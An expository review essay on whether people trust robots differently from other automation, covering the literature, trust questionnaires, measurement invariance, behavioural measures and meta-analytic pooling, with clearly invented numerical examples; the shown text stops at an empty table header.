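# Do People Trust Robots Differently from Other Automated Systems?

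## The claim, and what would count as a difference

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied trust in automation since the 1980s, largely because people often rely on automated systems too much or refuse to use them. Automation means a machine doing a task that a person used to do, as when an autopilot holds an aircraft's course or a controller runs part of a paper mill. Robots are machines with bodies that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. There is less research on trust in robots, and it is more recent. Researchers have borrowed many of its concepts from the work on automation. How many of the older findings also apply to robots depends on whether people trust a robot the way they trust an autopilot or an alarm.

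### The argument of 2011

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Hancock, Billings and colleagues suggested that people's trust "may differ for robots versus other forms of automation". Unlike most other automated systems, they wrote, robots are mobile, sometimes resemble people or animals, and often act at a distance from the people who direct or rely on them. But the difference in trust still had to be shown empirically, and "few if any such direct comparisons" existed.

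They then suggested that one could instead start by assuming that trust in robots and trust in automation have the same fundamental characteristics, and revise the assumption as evidence against it comes in. Two months later, the US Army Research Laboratory published a longer version, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, in which Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) worded the alternative more strongly, saying that one can start from the view that the two kinds of trust "do not differ significantly". People could come to trust two machines in the same way, and lose that trust after the same failures, yet trust one far less than the other. That outcome would contradict the second wording but not the first.

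Hancock and colleagues could not test either view on their own data. In their meta-analysis, they statistically pooled earlier studies but left out those of decision aids (automation that gives advice or warnings and leaves the action to a person) because a decision aid is not a robot. Their finding that a robot's performance mattered more for trust than its other attributes is therefore only about robots.

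The inference also has a gap, because some robots lack mobility, lifelike form or action at a distance, and some other machines have them. A lift moves, while a factory welding arm is fixed to the floor and looks like no animal. An engineer in a control room can open a valve a kilometre away without a robot. A robot and another automated system can therefore differ in several features at once, and a difference in trust could come from any of them, or from something the 2011 passage leaves out, such as novelty or what people have seen in films. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a recent paper on robots that adapt to their users, has a longer list of what a body adds to screen-based AI, including gaze, posture, gesture and the ability to handle objects. It adds that users often see a robot with a body as an intentional, socially present agent. The more features differ, the harder it is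 to learn from a simple comparison which of them affects trust. Claims about individual features, such as movement or human form, are easier to test than a claim about robots as a class, and some may hold while others fail.

### Trust and reliance in a parking space

A parking sensor that beeps faster as the bumper nears a wall is a decision aid, since it warns the driver, who still steers. A car that steers itself into the space is automation, since it does what the driver used to do. By the definition above it is also a robot, since it has a body, senses the kerb and moves. Robots that take over human work are one kind of automation, which is why the 2011 passage compares them with *other* forms of it.

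*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition Hancock and colleagues later adopted. A driver using automated parking is in such a situation, because she cannot see the rear corner of the car and will have to pay for any dent. Reliance is what the driver does, such as taking both hands off the wheel. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, but other things can intervene along the way. One driver may trust the system completely and still park by hand because switching it on takes longer, while another may think poorly of it but use it because of a stiff neck. A difference in how much people rely on two machines therefore doesn't establish that they trust them differently.

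Reliability is the share of cases in which a system does its task correctly. Suppose the car parks itself correctly 98 times in 100 in a marked bay but only 70 times in 100 along a kerb. A driver who trusts it highly in bays and is wary at kerbs has calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them even though they could have helped.

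Lee and See name three grounds for a driver's trust. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as parking cleanly forty times in a row. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. A driver who knows that the sensors miss thin posts, for example, will watch for them. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the driver is using it as they intended. In trust between people, performance corresponds to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence, the sense that the other person means us well. With a parking system, any benevolence belongs to the designers. Hancock and colleagues observed the same of technology in general. People swear at a machine that fails, but they know that a remote human designer is behind it.

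### The case for treating robots separately

Two years before the 2011 article, Desai, Stubbs, Steinfeld and Yanco (2009) argued in *Creating Trustworthy Robots* that findings about automation might not apply to robots, because most of the experiments used simulated systems with no body, gave them one rigid task and held their reliability constant. A working robot has noisy sensors and varied tasks, and its level of autonomy changes, so that a person steers it at one moment and it steers itself at the next. In the longer 2011 version, Hancock and colleagues cite them for the view that robotics brings in a degree of uncertainty and vulnerability that automation lacks. Lee and See's definition of trust includes both conditions, so on this view a robot gives people more occasion to trust or distrust than an alarm does.

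This is a largely fair description of laboratory practice. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, confirm that studies of reliability in automation typically fix an error rate and average the results over a session. They also describe a line of work that did neither. In experiments on process control, Lee and Moray exposed operators to continual faults and found that trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then slowly recovered while the faults continued. More importantly, these practices are features of the experiments, not of automation. An autopilot in icing conditions also has noisy sensors and many modes. Comparing a robot in the field with a decision aid in a laboratory therefore compares the settings rather than the types of system.

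Lewis and colleagues distinguish robots from conventional automation by their autonomy. Conventional automation does what its designers programmed, whereas an autonomous robot can respond to situations that nobody anticipated, and they argue that this makes trust in it more complex. That may be true, but software without a body can have the same kind of autonomy. The relevant distinction is then between autonomous and pre-programmed systems, and robots can be either.

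Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, expected "critical differences" for another reason. Earlier experiments had found that people hand a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. But a soldier facing a bomb may send the robot every time, however good he is at defusing bombs and even if he expects the robot to fail, because the alternative is to go himself. This is a difference in why people rely on a machine, but it is weak evidence about trust, because the soldier would make the same choice whether he trusted the robot a great deal or hardly at all.

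A test of the 2011 claim has to compare a robot with another machine. Suppose a questionnaire asks drivers how uneasy they would feel if another driver parked beside their car, and how uneasy if a self-parking car did. More unease about the self-parking car would not show that people trust robots differently from other automated systems, because the questionnaire compares a machine with a person. If people dislike having any machine move cars near theirs, the result would be the same even if the self-parking car's body and movement had no effect. A better test could compare, for instance, a wheeled robot that carries cars to their bays with a fixed conveyor that does the same job. The questionnaire also measures discomfort, which is not the same as trust, and respondents would have to guess how well a self-parking car parks.

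People react to the label "machine" even when no robot is present. Lewis and colleagues describe two studies in which participants received identical advice from an expert system and believed that it came either from a person or from a computer. In one study, participants were more confident in the "human" advice, though they agreed with it no more often. In the other, they agreed more with the expert system but had less confidence in it. The direction of the difference between person and machine thus depends on the measure. Subtracting trust in people from trust in robots therefore combines any effect specific to robots with how people feel about computers.

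### How the assumption of similarity spread

Few later authors have made the suggested comparison. Many simply take a position, and some cite the 2011 article as support for similarity. For *Robots for surgeons?*, Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024) surveyed 197 people about robotic surgery. They note that robots often differ from automated systems in design, movement and appearance and often work at a distance, which they say legitimately raises the question of whether trust in robots forms differently. In the next sentence, they say that the literature suggests similar factors and cognitive processes, and that they assumed this. They cite three works, including the article by Hancock and colleagues, which offered similarity as a starting point and reported no comparison, and Lee and See's review, which is about automation.

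The assumption then shaped the questionnaire, which Szabó and colleagues based on 22 factors that an earlier review had identified for automated systems. They asked only about surgical robots. Willingness to undergo robotic surgery correlated most strongly with the robot's perceived reliability (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match), while liking its appearance correlated at 0.46. Without the same questions about another machine, such as an automated infusion pump, we can't tell whether 0.46 is high for a machine. Because the list came from research on automation, it would also miss any factor that applies only to robots. The survey asked about operations in which a surgeon uses the robot, and belief in the surgeon's competence correlated with willingness at 0.53, so respondents were partly trusting the surgeon.

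Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) make a more guarded version of the claim in *More Than a Feeling*, an experiment in which a humanoid household robot approached people. They treat robots as advanced automated systems and expect many findings from aviation and driving to transfer, but they also list ways in which household robots differ. These robots enter people's personal space, move flexibly and may handle objects. Their users are untrained, and people bring attitudes to them, including fear. Only the differences in space and movement describe the machine. Because the users' training also differs, a comparison between household robots and autopilots would partly be a comparison between householders and pilots.

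### Four meanings of "differ"

These authors disagree partly over what the claim "people trust robots differently" means. It can mean at least four things, and the same data can support one meaning and refute another.

The simplest difference would be in the level of trust, with people trusting a robot more or less than another machine that does the same job equally reliably. Most readers will take the 2011 passage to mean this. Such a difference would matter in practice because both machines deserve the same trust, so people would be miscalibrated about at least one of them.

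The claim can also be about the weight of each cause, meaning how much it moves trust. Perhaps people judge a decision aid almost entirely by its record and a robot partly by its face. An example with invented figures shows how this differs from a claim about the level of trust. Let *R* be the number of tasks out of 100 that a machine gets right, and measure trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that trust in a decision aid equals *R*, while trust in a robot equals 40 + 0.5*R*, because people start with a favourable impression of the robot but give its record half as much weight. At *R* = 80 both score 80, and an experimenter who tested only there would report no difference. At *R* = 60 people trust the robot more, by 70 to 60, and at *R* = 95 they trust it less, by 87.5 to 95. Until someone has settled the weights, there may be no single answer to whether people trust robots more or less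 than decision aids.

Robots might also differ from other machines in how far trust falls after an error or how long it takes to recover, even if people trust both equally at the start and again a month later. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang in which a diagnostic aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%. People who used it rated it as less reliable than people whose aid had been 80% reliable throughout. Trust thus depends on the order of events as well as on their average. A single questionnaire at the end of a session would miss differences in how trust changes, and Hancock and colleagues found that nearly all the research on trust in robots had measured trust once, after the interaction.

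The remaining meaning, a difference in the kind of trust, is the hardest to pin down. Ososky and colleagues separate trust in ability, the belief that a machine can do the task, from trust in intention, the belief that it is not deceptive and acts for the team's good. Trust in automation is usually trust in ability. People readily attribute human traits to robots (anthropomorphism), so their trust in robots may also involve trust in intention. A person might then feel betrayed when a robot fails, a reaction that would be odd toward a thermostat. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) grants that attributing moral qualities to today's robots may seem counterintuitive, but treats people's tendency to do so, especially when a robot fails, as something to study in its own right. It also notes that researchers often assume trust in intelligent machines works like trust between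 people.

A difference in kind would be the most serious of the four for anyone who wants to reuse findings about automation, because equal scores for a robot and an alarm might then reflect different attitudes. To establish such a difference, a researcher has to show that social or moral trust matters for robots and matters less, or not at all, for a machine without a robot's body. Showing that people respond socially to robots is not enough, because they respond socially to plain software too. Lee and See report that dominant people tend to prefer a program that uses phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people tend to prefer one that qualifies its advice with "perhaps".

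### Total and remaining difference

Each of these meanings covers two differences, depending on what the researcher holds equal. The total difference is the gap between a robot and another machine as people actually encounter them. The remaining difference is the gap that persists when reliability and risk are the same. The robots people encounter may be less reliable than other machines and more dangerous when they fail. If people trust robots less for those reasons, their trust does differ, but no new theory is needed to explain it.

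Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fixed sorting line in a warehouse puts 95 parcels in 100 in the right place, and its errors hurt nobody. A mobile robot doing the same work gets 80 in 100 right because its camera misreads labels, and when it makes an error it may run into someone. The workers apply the same rule to every machine: trust equals the number of correct parcels in 100, minus 10 if an error could injure a person.

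| Machine | Correct parcels in 100 | Could an error injure someone? | Trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sorting line | 95 | No | 95 |
| Mobile robot as delivered | 80 | Yes | 70 |
| Mobile robot with a better camera | 95 | Yes | 85 |
| Mobile robot with a better camera and padding | 95 | No | 95 |

The total difference of 25 points is large, but 15 of those points come from the camera and 10 from the danger of collision. No difference remains after that, because the workers' rule does not depend on whether a machine is a robot. A researcher who compared only the machines in the top two rows would measure the total correctly but wrongly attribute it to distrust of robots.

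The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the workers add 25 points for any machine with a friendly face, and the robot is delivered with one. It scores 95, the same as the sorting line, so the total difference is zero. But the remaining difference is 25 points, which is dangerous because the workers trust a machine that misplaces one parcel in five as much as one that misplaces one in twenty.

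Real cases seldom show how much of people's trust in a robot comes from its performance. Hancock and colleagues describe two military examples. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. The US military also deployed an armed robot called SWORD in Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it after technical malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Performance could explain much of the trust in Sgt. Talon, which was very good at disposing of bombs, and the distrust of SWORD. Soldiers would presumably also avoid a fixed gun turret with the same fault. The medals are harder to explain by performance alone, and if they suggest anything, it is a difference in kind between trust in robots and trust in other automated systems.

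A hospital manager about to buy delivery robots cares about the total difference, because staff will meet the robots as they are. Someone who wants to know whether forty years of findings about automation apply to robots needs the remaining difference. The points that Desai and colleagues raised about noisy sensors and shifting autonomy are mostly reasons to expect a total difference. The features that Hancock and colleagues named would produce a remaining difference if they matter in themselves.

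Holding reliability equal is ambiguous, because two machines may have the same true record while people believe that the robot's is worse. Ososky and colleagues argue that this belief affects how people use the machine more than the true record does. Suppose newcomers trust a robot less than the sorting line on the first morning because they expect it to fail, but trust the two equally after watching both for a week. Miller and colleagues call the trust people form from what they know before the interaction "initial learned trust", and the trust they adjust during it "dynamic learned trust". The gap in this example comes from the robot's reputation, since it closes with experience. A gap that lasted through a week of identical performance would be much stronger evidence that the body itself matters. Researchers need to specify which kind of gap they are studying, and they can't distinguish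 the two with a single rating at first sight.

Risk is even harder to compare across studies. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that studies of trust in robots often overlook vulnerability, even though trust is often defined in terms of it. If a study does not record what participants stood to lose, nobody can later match it with a study of automation that had the same stakes. The domain of use also matters. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, had reason from several existing models to expect trust to vary by domain even among ordinary automated systems, and noted that earlier work had not examined this within a single study. A surgical robot and a navigation app differ in domain and stakes as well as in physical form.

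Comparing robots with other automated systems at equal risk can show whether movement lowers trust only by making robots dangerous. Lewis and colleagues report that people use an automated system less when bad consequences are more probable, and that after losing trust in it they take longer to return to it when the risk is high. If movement lowers trust only through danger, this existing account also covers robots, once their level of risk is taken into account. If people trust a slow, padded robot differently from a fixed machine with the same record and the same stakes, the account leaves out something that affects trust. The comparison has a limit, because robots are risky *because* they move, and arguably a machine that cannot collide with anything is hardly a robot. Finding no difference at equal risk would therefore not make robots and alarms interchangeable in practice.

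## Measuring trust so that robots and other machines can be compared

To compare trust in a robot with trust in an alarm, a researcher needs a score that means the same thing for both. Most researchers use questionnaires. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), found that 26.5% of the studies relied on questions the researchers wrote themselves, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?" Only 20.6% used a validated questionnaire, meaning one that has been checked for consistent answers and for scores that change when trust should change. Validated questionnaires also differ considerably in what they measure and which machines they suit.

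### Four questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from research on automation. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000, after statistically grouping words that people link to trust in machines. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists its 12 items. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I can trust the system". Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, and researchers usually reverse the distrust items and average all 12.

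Averaging the trust and distrust items into one score treats distrust as the opposite of trust, as Jian and colleagues proposed. McGrath and colleagues instead found that the trust items formed one factor and the distrust items another. A factor is a set of items whose answers rise and fall together and so seem to reflect one underlying attitude. The reversed wording of the distrust items may have caused the split, however. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues also found separate trust and distrust factors when they tested a questionnaire on trust in AI with 1,485 people.

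The items refer only to "the system", so researchers can easily reword them for robots. They often shorten the scale too. For example, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) measures trust in robots with four items adapted from it. Three match Jian's items on reliability, trust and confidence. The fourth, that the robot "is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms", matches none of the 12 and combines two questions. Shortening alone can shift scores. When McGrath and colleagues described the same poorly performing phone-plan assistant to two groups, it averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on a three-item version. If a researcher compared a robot's score on a short form with an alarm's score on the full scale, the difference in questionnaires alone could produce a gap of that size.

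Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2016) has 40 items and was designed for robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "dependable", "friendly", "lifelike" or "a good teammate", and how often it will "malfunction", "tell the truth" or "know the difference between friend and foe". According to *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024), Schaefer drew the initial list of items from the literature and from older trust scales. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue that checks questionnaires against quality criteria, gives the paper that introduced the scale a rating of 31%, because the paper has no definition of trust, no factor analysis and no statistic for reliability (the consistency of the answers). The short form has 14 items, of which the database's reviewers could identify only 11. Those 11 leave out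 "friendly" and "lifelike" but include items such as "reliable" and "provide feedback". Kohn, de Visser and colleagues reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) and judged the short form a better choice than the full scale for automation without a body.

Yagoda and Gillan's scale (2012) covers the whole setting in which a robot works. The HRI Scale Database's entry on the *HRI trust scale* lists items such as "The sensor data is dependable", "The physical environment is reliable" and "Team leadership is accessible". Yagoda and Gillan used factor analysis to select the items, and the scale scores 77% on the same checklist, although they had fewer than ten respondents for each initial item. The scale is awkward for comparing machines because most of its items concern the operator, the team, the task or the surroundings, so a robot could outscore a better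 one just by having a better crew. The scale also refers to "end effectors", the grippers or tools at the end of a robot's arm, which an alarm doesn't have.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is the only one of the four whose makers intended it for people, robots, AI and animals. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes its development. Participants first placed each of 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", between trust in an agent's capacity and trust that it will not put one at risk. Malle and Ullman expected the words to form two groups but found four. For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into as many unlabelled bins as they liked, from two to six, and then named the bins. This produced five groups of four items each. The "reliable" and "competent" groups make up performance trust,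 and the "ethical", "transparent" and "benevolent" groups make up moral trust. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20 items, including "predictable", "meticulous", "sincere" and "has goodwill".

A difference in kind between trust in robots and trust in other machines would presumably involve moral trust, so it matters whether the MDMT can separate moral trust from performance trust. People's ratings of actual agents usually fall into two factors rather than five, and the subscales correlate highly, often above 0.5. However, Ullman found in his dissertation that information about an agent's kindness changed ratings on the benevolence subscale more than on the others. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports an experiment in which a small humanoid deliberately violated people's trust. Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003),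 while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). With 14 usable participants and the second p-value so close to the usual 0.05 threshold, this is only weak evidence that the two can change separately.

Malle and Ullman recommend choosing subscales to fit the machine. They suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, while a talking social robot may need the moral items too. This is sensible in a study of one machine, but it would decide the outcome of a comparison in advance, because researchers can't detect moral trust in a car without asking people about it.

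### Two questionnaires, one robot

Kessler, Larios and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of Trust Measures in Human–Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested whether a scale for trust in automation and a scale for trust in robots could replace each other. Participants used both to rate their trust in the same robot scenarios. The two scales gave conflicting results, and Kessler and colleagues concluded that they may measure separate constructs and so may not be interchangeable.

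Both scores were about a robot and nobody rated an alarm, so the conflict between them doesn't show that trust in robots is different from trust in automation. It could come from any difference between the questionnaires, including their wording and response formats. Two scales written for automation can also measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani et al., 2024) compared Jian's scale with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to Lee and See's theory, and also found two distinct constructs that were only weakly related.

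*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) compared an automation scale, the MDMT and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust, at least when something had clearly broken it. A researcher who only wants to know whether trust dropped after an error may therefore get the same answer from any of them. When comparing two machines, it is safer to use the same questionnaire for both, though its questions may not mean the same thing for each machine.

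### Items that people reject

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) checked whether people think trust questionnaire items apply to robots. In their first study, 78 people read a story in which a non-humanoid robot guides them through an office during a fire alarm. Each person then filled in one of four questionnaires and could mark any item "non-applicable to this robot" or "non-applicable to robots in general".

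On average, people marked 34.3% of the MDMT's moral items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 6.7% of its performance items and none of the items in Schaefer's short form. Almost half (46.6%) marked "principled" as not applicable, and 42.8% did the same for "truthful" and "benevolent". However, people marked 14.7% of Schaefer's items as not applicable to the particular robot they were rating, since it makes little sense to rate how well a robot communicates when it cannot talk.

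These judgements depended on the situation. In a second study, 126 people read either the evacuation story or one about a talking humanoid that breaks a promise during a computer game. Participants who could opt out of items marked 19.4% of the moral items as non-applicable to robots in general after the evacuation story, and 4.0% after the game story. People's ideas about what a robot can be seem to depend on which robot they read about. Those ideas may shift even more between a robot and an alarm, and the two machines' moral trust scores would then be averages over different items.

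Half the participants in the second study could not opt out of answering, but this made no significant difference to the overall scores. After the evacuation story, for example, the moral items averaged 4.03 out of 7 with or without the option. That is reassuring, but with 31 and 35 people in the two groups, the data are compatible with a shift of about 0.4 points in either direction. The explanations people gave in the first study are more worrying. One participant wrote "I don't see how the robot can be disingenuous", and people who reasoned this way often gave the top rating, while others gave a low rating because they held that robots have no feelings. People also tended to choose "neither agree nor disagree" for items that others had rejected, so a 4 may mean moderate trust or no opinion.

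Researchers disagree about whether to keep moral items in trust scales for machines. *Mortal vs. Machine*, which presents a short scale for comparing people with robots, leaves out benevolence because today's robots cannot have goodwill and because many people skip such items. Its scale covers ability and shared values. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues advise keeping the moral items and letting people opt out of them. Their advice seems better for comparing machines. If 40% of people opted out of rating how benevolent an alarm is and 5% opted out for a robot, the gap would be evidence about whether trust in the two differs, which a scale without the item would miss.

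### High correlations and different levels

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) write in *The Development of Overtrust* that empirical studies have found trust in robots and trust in automation to be "strongly correlated". They give no figures, and one of the four works they cite for this is again Lee and See's review of automation.

*Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of questionnaires, reports that scores on a scale of trust in social service robots correlated at 0.84 with scores on a scale about technology and at 0.78 with scores on a scale of trust between people. If the first correlation is taken to show that people trust robots as they trust other technology, the second would also show that they trust robots almost as they trust people. A simpler explanation for both is that some respondents give high ratings on every questionnaire.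 By contrast, *Trust in the Danger Zone* reports a correlation of only 0.24 between people's expectations of automation in general and their intention to rely on robots, but a weak correlation was likely anyway because an expectation and an intention are different things.

Even a perfect correlation between people's trust in two machines would not show whether they trust both equally. Suppose five warehouse workers rate their trust in an alarm at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and their trust in a robot at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is exactly 1, yet every worker trusts the robot 20 points less. A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the group's average, so it stays the same if everyone's rating of the robot drops by the same amount. It can show that the people who are more trusting of one machine are also more trusting of the other.

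### When equal scores mean equal trust

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if equal scores mean equal trust whichever kind of machine people rate. Statisticians test for it with a simple model of how an answer comes about:

score on an item = intercept + loading × trust

An item's loading is how much its score rises when trust rises by one point. Its intercept is the score it would have if trust were zero, so the intercept captures anything else that raises or lowers the answer. The test has three steps, and each sets a stricter requirement for the questionnaire than the one before.

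The researcher first checks that the items form the same factors for both machines. For a robot, "sincere" and "ethical" might form a moral factor separate from "reliable". For an alarm, people might read "sincere" as an odd word for "accurate", and all the items would form one factor, leaving no moral score to compare. This check can't reveal such a difference in very short scales, because a one-factor model with three items fits any data perfectly.

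Next, the loadings, which are how much each item's rating changes with trust, must be the same for both machines. Suppose that two extra points of trust raise a robot's rating on "friendly" by one point but leave an alarm's unchanged, because people don't think of alarms as friendly. If trust in both machines rises equally, the robot will seem to have gained more. With equal loadings, a researcher can compare changes in trust and the relations between trust and other variables.

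Average trust scores can be compared only if the intercepts are equal too. For example, hospital nurses might trust an alarm and a delivery robot equally, at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three items have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, so both machines score 4 on them. The item "friendly" has a loading of 0.5 for both machines, but its intercept is 1 for the alarm and 3 for the robot, which has a smiling face. The robot therefore averages 4.25 across the four items and the alarm 3.75, although the nurses trust them equally.

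| Item | Alarm | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 | 4 |
| Dependable | 4 | 4 |
| I can trust it | 4 | 4 |
| Friendly | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 |
| Average | 3.75 | 4.25 |

The robot scores half a point higher although nobody trusts it more. Researchers usually express such a gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). A *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the nurses' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the smile alone produces a medium effect. The first two steps of the test would not detect this, because the factors and the loadings are the same.

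The researcher fits the model to both sets of ratings, forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and checks after each step whether the fit gets clearly worse. If one item causes the worse fit, the researcher can drop it or let its intercept differ between the two sets. Without "friendly", both machines in the example score 4.

Deleting the item requires a judgement about why it works differently for robots. The example stipulated that friendliness had nothing to do with the extra points of trust, but in real data nobody knows this. If people rely on a robot partly because they think it means well, the item may reflect a real difference in the kind of trust they have, and deleting it would hide that difference. A failed test therefore shows that the averages aren't comparable, but not why.

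As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of invariance between robots and other AI systems. The nearest is *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks* (2026), which found that a recent questionnaire worked equivalently across two tasks. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, about large language models, reports invariance between men and women, not between types of system. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, by Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, offers an instrument for chatbots, virtual agents and social robots, but being designed for all three does not guarantee that it works the same way for each.

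The missing test affects data that already exist. McGrath and colleagues gave Jian's scale to people who had read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. Across good and bad performance, the car averaged 3.73 and the assistant 4.20. People may trust a machine with a body less, or they may give higher ratings to the item "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome" for any heavy, moving machine, however much they trust it. The stories also described different failures. When they varied the systems' integrity instead of their performance, the averages were 3.90 for the car and 3.97 for the assistant.

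### Measuring behaviour

Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by observing what people do. Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures, and people often produce the data just by doing a task.

The most common measure of trust is how often people follow a machine's advice. The simple rate of agreement overstates trust because it includes cases in which the person would have made the same choice alone. Some experimenters therefore have participants answer first and count only the times they switch to the machine's answer. Even then, busy people may follow the advice because they have no time to think about it, rather than because they trust the machine.

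When a machine acts instead of advising, experimenters can count how often people take back control. *Trust* (Law and Scheutz, 2019), a survey of 33 experiments, describes one in which participants could stop a robot as it cleared objects off a table, and the experimenters took fewer interventions as a sign of more trust. In another, people rode in a simulated autonomous vehicle that drove the same way in both conditions. Those who expected an electric shock if it crashed took the wheel more often and said they did not trust it, but the higher stakes alone could have made them rely on it less. People's confidence in their own skill also affects how often they intervene. Intervention rates are especially hard to compare between a robot and a fixed machine. Stopping a robot may mean stepping into its path, while silencing an alarm takes one button, so people who trust the two equally could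 still intervene at different rates.

Checking on a machine is a milder form of intervention. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they could go on an excursion or make a dull drive to check that the cat had eaten. They checked less and less as the robot kept working, until it failed three days in a row in the fourth week. Ullrich and colleagues use this choice as a measure of trust, but concede that such behaviour may be "mindless" habit.

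Response times are harder to interpret because trust can shorten or lengthen them. A person who trusts a machine tends to accept its advice quickly, but may react slowly when something goes wrong because they have stopped paying attention. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on reaction times mixed. With robots, people may also wait for an arm to finish moving before they decide anything, which adds a further delay.

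Economists devised the trust game to study trust between people. A participant receives money and may send some of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner can return a share or keep everything. Researchers have also used the game with machines as partners, measuring trust by the amount sent. It is one of the few behavioural measures that come near trust in a partner's intentions, which matters because Law and Scheutz found a lack of objective measures for the social side of trust. But participants usually play the game after the main task, and it has little to do with that task. A person might also send a robot nothing because robots have no use for money, or send a lot because they enjoy gambling.

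### Recording both attitude and behaviour

Factors other than trust also affect each of these behaviours, so none can replace a questionnaire. But questionnaires may miss how trust changes during a task, and people who fill them in afterwards may have forgotten how they felt when an error happened. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) therefore interpreted answers from two robot trust scales alongside behaviour.

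The choice of measure can reverse a result. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants did the same task with a partner that the experimenters described as an AI, a robot or a person. The robot scored higher than the human partner on reliance (a rate of 0.28 against 0.22) and on the MDMT (3.87 against 3.31), but lower on a simple trust rating during the task (3.30 against 3.66). Each group had only about 33 people, and these gaps are small compared with the variation between participants, so they may be due to chance. But an experimenter who had used only one of the measures would have had no reason to doubt the ranking it gave. Ratings and behaviour also did not match in staged building evacuations led by a robot.

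A disagreement between trust ratings and behaviour can be informative. If workers rate a mobile robot and a conveyor as equally trustworthy but stop the robot twice as often, the likely causes are the danger of a collision or how easy the robot is to stop. If they rate the robot lower but leave both machines running, they may have no practical alternative. An experimenter with only the behavioural data would report distrust of robots in the first case and no difference in trust in the second.

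## What pooled studies of robots and of automation show

The easiest way to compare trust in robots with trust in other automation is to compare the existing pooled studies of each, which requires no new participants. At best, this can show whether the same factors affect trust equally in both kinds of machine. It can't show which kind people trust more, because a pooled effect measures how much a factor changes trust, not how high trust is.

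### How a meta-analysis pools effects

A meta-analysis first turns each study's result into an effect size on a common scale. If the researchers changed something and compared groups, this is usually *d*. If they measured two things without changing either, it is the correlation *r*, for which Hancock and colleagues treat 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large. The analyst then takes a weighted average:

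pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

The 2011 analysis of robots weighted each effect by 1 divided by its variance, a measure of how much chance could have shifted it. Larger studies therefore count for more. Suppose one study finds a *d* of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and a smaller one finds 0.8 with a variance of 0.04. Their weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled effect is (20 + 20) ÷ 125 = 0.32, well below the plain average of 0.5. The pooled effect is useful only if the studies investigated roughly the same thing.

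### The 2011 figures for robots

Hancock and colleagues collected 168 articles and kept 19. They sorted the possible causes of trust into robot, human and environmental factors. They then split the robot factors into performance (such as reliability and false alarms) and attributes (such as personality, human-like features and proximity). The brackets below show 95% confidence intervals, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

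| Cause | Correlation *r* | Studies | Experimental *d* | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
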